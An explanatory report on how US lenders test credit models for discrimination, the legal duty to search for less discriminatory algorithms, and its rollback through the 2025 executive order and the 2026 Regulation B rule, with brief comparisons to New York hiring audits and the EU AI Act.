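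Teams still run short of time. Some of van der Maden's interviewees said that teams released products without evaluating them, or found faults late and released the products anyway. Deng and colleagues report that recent studies suggest language models have widened the gaps in practitioners' knowledge, and that designers and policy staff find them harder to understand than earlier systems. They also warn that most research up to August 2025 concerned older kinds of machine learning, so nobody yet knows how far its findings apply to language models.

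The shortage of demographic data still prevents the association from finding out whether real tenants from group Y wait longer for repairs, perhaps because they describe faults differently or give up after the first reply. The name test can't show this because it measures only how the product responds to invented tenants whose messages are identical except for the names.

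## Does a legal duty to test for discrimination remove the obstacles?

Most companies in the studies described so far could choose whether to look for unfairness, but American lenders have had much less choice. Federal law has forbidden discrimination in credit for about 50 years, and for most of that time lenders have used statistical formulas to decide who gets a loan. If a legal duty could remove the obstacles that other practitioners report, we should see that in lending.

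Black and colleagues studied how this duty works inside lenders by interviewing 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers for up to an hour each. They had approached more than 100 people, all with experience of testing for discrimination, and interviewed nobody from the smaller lenders. Their account therefore probably describes the more careful part of the industry. It also describes the period just before the federal government began to withdraw the duty.

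### What the law demands

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages and renting, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers credit of every kind. For decades regulators enforced both laws against disparate impact as well as disparate treatment, so a lender could break the law with a neutral rule that produced an unjustified gap between groups.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) illustrates the three steps of a disparate-impact lawsuit with a woman who is refused a loan. She first shows that the lender approves men and women at different rates. The lender may reply that its model serves a legitimate purpose because it predicts default reasonably well. She can still win if she produces another model that predicts default equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates. Lawyers call such a substitute a less discriminatory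 alternative, or a less discriminatory algorithm when it is a model.

Few refused applicants could build a rival credit model. But regulators also examine lenders, sending staff to inspect their files and models whether or not anyone has complained. Examiners can tell a lender to correct a weakness and, if it doesn't, pass the case on for formal enforcement. Employment law has no similar examinations, and the federal agency that enforces it relies almost entirely on complaints from people who think an employer has discriminated against them.

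### How a lender tests a model

Procedures varied between lenders, but staff typically began by rating a model's risk based on what it did and how directly it affected customers. Models that approved or priced loans got the fullest set of tests, and those that affected customers less directly got fewer.

Reviewers then checked the model's input variables to prevent disparate treatment. They removed protected attributes, asked whether each remaining variable had an intuitive connection to loan repayment, and calculated whether any correlated closely enough with race or sex to act as a substitute. Some institutions sorted variables into a green list for those with a clear link to credit, a yellow list for those needing more analysis, and a red list for those staff could not use. Earnest's Cohort Default Rate, which penalised applicants for the defaults of other people from their college, is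 the kind of variable this review should catch.

Models with the highest risk rating also went through tests for disparate impact. A common test is the adverse impact ratio, the approval rate for a protected group divided by the rate for a comparison group. If a lender approves 20% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Equal approval rates would give a ratio of 1.

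A lender that approves 2% of one group and 5% of the other also has a ratio of 0.4, though the gap is 3 percentage points instead of 30. The ratio doesn't account for sample size either. If only ten people from each group applied and the lender approved two and five of them, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. With 100,000 applicants in each group, approval rates of 49% and 50% would differ by far more than chance allows, but the ratio would be 0.98 and few people would call the gap important. Lenders therefore checked whether a disparity was both statistically and practically significant, though they set different thresholds for further action.

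Some institutions used a much weaker test. A lawyer said that their institution compared the model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and treated the model as low risk if it didn't make the existing gap worse. If 20% of one group and 10% of another defaulted in the past, and the model predicts the same rates, it would pass, even with an adverse impact ratio of 0.4. This check can show that a model exaggerates a group's risk, but not whether an equally good model would refuse fewer people in that group.

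### Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

When a model showed a disparity, most of the interviewees' firms looked for a replacement model using "drop-one" analysis. They removed one variable, retrained the model, recorded the results, put the variable back and removed the next. In the following invented example, the lender approves half of group A throughout.

| Model | Accuracy | Approval rate for group B | Adverse impact ratio |
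|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 90.0% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Without the college's default rate | 89.8% | 36% | 0.72 |
| Without time at current address | 89.9% | 31% | 0.62 |
| Without income | 84.0% | 38% | 0.76 |

Most people would choose the second model, which approves a fifth more of group B with almost the same accuracy. Dropping income narrows the gap further but makes the model perform much worse.

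The method suits a model with a handful of variables that each matter separately, but it fails when several carry the same information. If the model also includes the average test score at each applicant's college, removing either college variable may change little, because the other takes its place. The lender would have to remove both. With 20 variables, the lender would train 20 models if it drops one at a time, 190 if it drops pairs, and more than a million if it tries every combination. Modern models can have far more variables. One engineer and former regulator called drop-one "an old school method" that no longer works.

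A few firms went further. They trained thousands of candidate models with different design choices, discarded those that performed more than 1% or 2% worse than the best, and picked the fairest of the rest.

This can work because models with the same accuracy often make different mistakes. Suppose groups A and B each have 400 reliable applicants and 100 who would default. One model refuses 40 reliable people in A and 80 in B, and another refuses 60 in each. Both also approve 20 defaulters from each group, so both are right 84% of the time. But the first approves 76% of A and 68% of B, while the second approves 72% of each. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues from this that a firm can almost certainly find a fairer model with some effort, unless its first model happened to be the fairest or was already as accurate as the data allow.

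*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives firms a rule for when to stop searching for a less discriminatory model. The rule addresses sceptics' objection that the search could go on forever because the next model might always be better. The firm states what it costs to train one more model and how much it values a reduction in the gap, then stops when the expected benefit of another model falls below the cost. If a model costs $50 to train and the firm values each percentage point of reduction at $10,000, it should stop once it expects another model to reduce the gap by less than 0.005 points.

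The firm can't know the expected gain exactly, so Hays and colleagues' method calculates an upper limit that the true figure is very unlikely to exceed. Gains shrink as the firm trains more models because, if each model is an independent random draw, the chance that the next one beats the best of the first 60 is only 1 in 61, and any improvement is usually small. On public credit and housing data, gains fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases they were tiny after fewer than ten.

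That largely answers the objection about endless searching, at least for retraining. It doesn't help a firm decide whether to change its variables or its data, which may matter more. The firm also chooses how much a smaller gap is worth, and a firm that chose $100 a point would stop searching almost immediately.

A court would have trouble judging a rival model on numbers alone. Laufer and colleagues prove this with a rule that approves everyone in the old data who repaid, and every later applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and produces no gap in approval rates between groups of new applicants, but no lender could stay in business using it. Any purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative has this weakness, because a court has no unseen data on which to test the rival. They conclude that courts must also ask whether an alternative is reasonable, for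 instance whether it is much more complicated than the original.

The law has also never settled how much a firm must pay for fairness. Hays and colleagues quote the federal housing department, which said in 2020 that firms need not bear "materially greater costs" and in 2023 that some extra cost would not by itself rule out a less discriminatory alternative.

### What the duty achieved

In interviews by Black and colleagues, everyone at an institution covered by these laws described a designated fair-lending unit, and nearly all believed that they had to test their models. By contrast, Ali and colleagues heard from only a few product managers, most of whom knew of no responsible-AI team at their company.

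Examinations drove this testing more than lawsuits did. The lawyer whose institution used past default rates said "we go through fair lending exams all the time", and that the institution documented its searches for alternatives mainly to avoid an unpleasant exam. Without the legal risk, the lawyer said, "we wouldn't even do this review". One fair-lending team also pointed to each new settlement with another company as a reason to raise its own standards. An outside supplier who knew the insurance industry had not seen regular testing there, and no one seemed to require it.

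Examinations probably work because they raise the chance that somebody finds the fault. An examiner can compare applicants, which a refused borrower cannot do. In the hypothetical product launch described earlier, a 10% chance of discovery made even an early test a bad investment. If examiners raised that chance to 50%, the company's expected loss would be $250,000, and the $60,000 test would clearly be worth running.

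Firms did not test every model, though. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change if it found a gap. Earnest, a consumer lender, allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact.

### Which obstacles remained

Fair-lending staff could advise, but at many institutions an executive could overrule them. One engineer said policy allowed an executive to decide that a fairer model was not worth its cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. The lawyer whose firm skipped some tests did not think regulators expected lenders to make "unprofitable decisions". Ethics staff at technology companies are in a similar position, except that a lending executive has to weigh the possibility of a regulatory examination.

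Much of the conflict was about how much performance a lender should give up. One supplier described modellers who had a model with a KS of 0.5 and would reject even an alternative that scored 0.49. The KS statistic measures how well a model separates people who default from people who repay. A model scoring 0.5 might flag 70% of defaulters and 20% of reliable borrowers at its best cut-off, while one scoring 0.49 might flag 69% and 20%. Testing the same model on another sample of 300 defaulters would typically shift the 70% by two or three points. So a modeller who insists on 0.5 may be rejecting a fairer model over a difference no bigger than noise.

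The same supplier noticed an inconsistency in how lenders treat lost performance. Models get worse as the economy and the applicants change, and a lender may let performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before it retrains. The supplier asked why a loss of that size should matter when the purpose is to reduce a disparity, if it doesn't matter for the safety of the business. This is a strong argument, though a lender could answer that it tolerates the slippage only because retraining is expensive, and that losses add up. Those reasons would justify a smaller allowance for fairness, but they wouldn't justify refusing one.

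Many lenders also separated the people who build models from those who test them. Builders could not see applicants' race or sex, in case they used it, and at some firms they could not see the test results either. An engineer described builders who would "just be told to change the model" without learning what was wrong with it. If two of a model's 50 variables cause most of the gap, the testers may know which two, while the builders have to guess, send back a new version and wait. One engineer tried to get builders and testers to talk to each other, made little progress, and gave this as part of the reason for leaving.

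Some firms had begun to let one team do both jobs, one after the other. The team finishes its best model, freezes that version as a reference point and only then measures disparities. This way, the testers don't have to learn how someone else's model works.

The separation comes from a fear that reducing disparate impact will lead to disparate treatment. Many lenders read the ban on deciding by race as a ban on using race anywhere in a model's development, which rules out most of the remedies in the fairness toolkits. Black and colleagues think this reading is mistaken, but it still affects practice. Lawyers generally approved when their firms used race only to choose among finished models. One engineer's firm went further and trained its model against a second one to reduce bias, and found this far more effective than dropping variables.

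Interviewees blamed vague guidance for much of the variety. Regulators told lenders to look for fairer models without saying how long to look or how much loss of performance to accept. One engineer and former regulator doubted that any two institutions did it exactly the same way. Several companies took advantage of the vagueness by accepting no loss of performance. In the invented table, that policy would leave the original model in place and deny loans to 6% of group B to preserve 0.2 points of accuracy.

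Vague guidance also made paperwork attractive to lenders. When a lender wanted to launch a model with a disparate impact, its staff wrote a memo for the regulator that listed the variables, the tests, any fairer alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. Such a memo can record an honest search for alternatives, but it can also replace one, since the law requires a business justification and not equal outcomes. The former regulator said many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of searching.

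Lenders had a few difficulties that smaller fairness projects might never face. One engineer counted a "2 by 7 matrix" of groups to protect, and a change that narrows the gap for one group can widen it for another. Regulation also did not remove the need for persuasion. One lawyer described asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmother to know what the company was doing.

### The duty since 2025

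The federal government has since abandoned much of the legal basis for this work. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order told agencies to make enforcing such liability a low priority and to review pending credit cases that relied on it. According to Black and colleagues, a memo at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had already ruled out bias cases based only on statistics before the order.

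The order's main argument is that disparate-impact liability treats unequal outcomes as nearly conclusive proof of discrimination and so pushes firms to balance their decisions by race. The lending interviews don't support this account of how the rule works in practice. Lenders routinely justified disparities by citing forecasts of lost profit or industry custom, and many worked hard to keep race out of their models. But the order is mostly about employment, where the pressures may differ.

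An executive order can't repeal a statute, and *Executive Order on Disparate Impact*, by the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax, explains that this one had no immediate effect on disparate-impact law. The credit rules changed through Regulation B, which implements ECOA. The CFPB proposed the change on 13 November 2025 and published the final version on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the agency removed the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, and now states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule also stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes.

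The CFPB expects lenders to save on monitoring, training and litigation and perhaps pass some of the savings on to customers, though it had no data to quantify this. It accepted that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit. The law firm Husch Blackwell, in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), counts about 64,500 public comments, most of them opposed.

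Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Two of the four plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are private companies that help lenders find and reduce discrimination in credit models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). They could lose business if lenders no longer need the tests. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to a later post on the same law blog (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second case in Boston's federal district court on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of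 Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

Both cases depend on whether ECOA itself forbids disparate impact, regardless of the regulation. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that it does. According to the law blog, the question will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well rule that it does not, because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims.

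Lenders still have reasons to test. Mortgage lenders can still be sued under the Fair Housing Act, which the new rule doesn't amend, and states can enforce their own laws. Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest less than three months after the executive order, though the order told the Attorney General to look for ways to override such state laws. But if examinations were the main reason lenders tested, as the interviewees said, many will probably test less now that federal examiners have stopped asking. Nobody has yet published a study of whether testing has declined.

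### Hiring audits in New York and high-risk systems in Europe

In July 2023, New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to job applicants from 13.

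The other employers may not have broken the law, because it lets employers largely decide for themselves whether their software counts as an automated hiring tool. Nearly all the published audits reported adverse impact ratios above 0.8, a rule-of-thumb threshold in employment cases. Either the audited tools produced unusually equal results across groups, or employers with worse results found reasons not to publish. An examiner could have found out which, because examiners can visit firms that have published nothing.

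In the European Union, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and take steps to reduce it. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act and widened access to sensitive data, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices. The EU therefore has no record of compliance yet to compare with American lending.

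### Should regulators say exactly what to do?

Some of the lending interviewees wanted regulators to set a number, such as how much performance a lender must give up for a fairer model. In favour of this, lenders did become more uniform where regulators were specific, as with the method for estimating race from surnames and addresses. A number would also end many arguments inside firms. If the regulator set the limit at 1%, for example, a fair-lending officer could tell a modeller that an alternative model within that limit is acceptable, and a company could no longer argue that refusing any loss of performance is a reasonable reading of the rules.

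The case against is that firms tend to do only what satisfies the regulator. Lenders tested for race and sex and mostly ignored other groups because examiners seemed content with that. They kept using drop-one analysis partly because regulators had accepted it, and one engineer's fair-lending department resisted improvements because it considered its methods "good enough". If a regulator had made drop-one compulsory when models had ten variables, lenders would have to run a test that hardly works on current models. The firms that trained thousands of candidate models could do so because the guidance was vague.

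These arguments concern different parts of the procedure, so a rule could satisfy much of both. Regulators could set how much performance a lender must be willing to give up and let the lender choose how to search. They could take the figure from the lender's own practice. For example, a lender that lets a model's performance slip by 2.5% before retraining would have to accept a fairer model that performs up to 2.5% worse. It could avoid this only by retraining more often, which is expensive. The figure would still need checking against actual losses, since a 2.5% drop in one performance measure may cost a large bank very little and a small one a great deal.

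Detailed rules can also be removed, though this takes longer than changing an examiner's priorities. A memo was enough to change what the CFPB looked for, but rewriting Regulation B took about eight months from proposal to taking effect.
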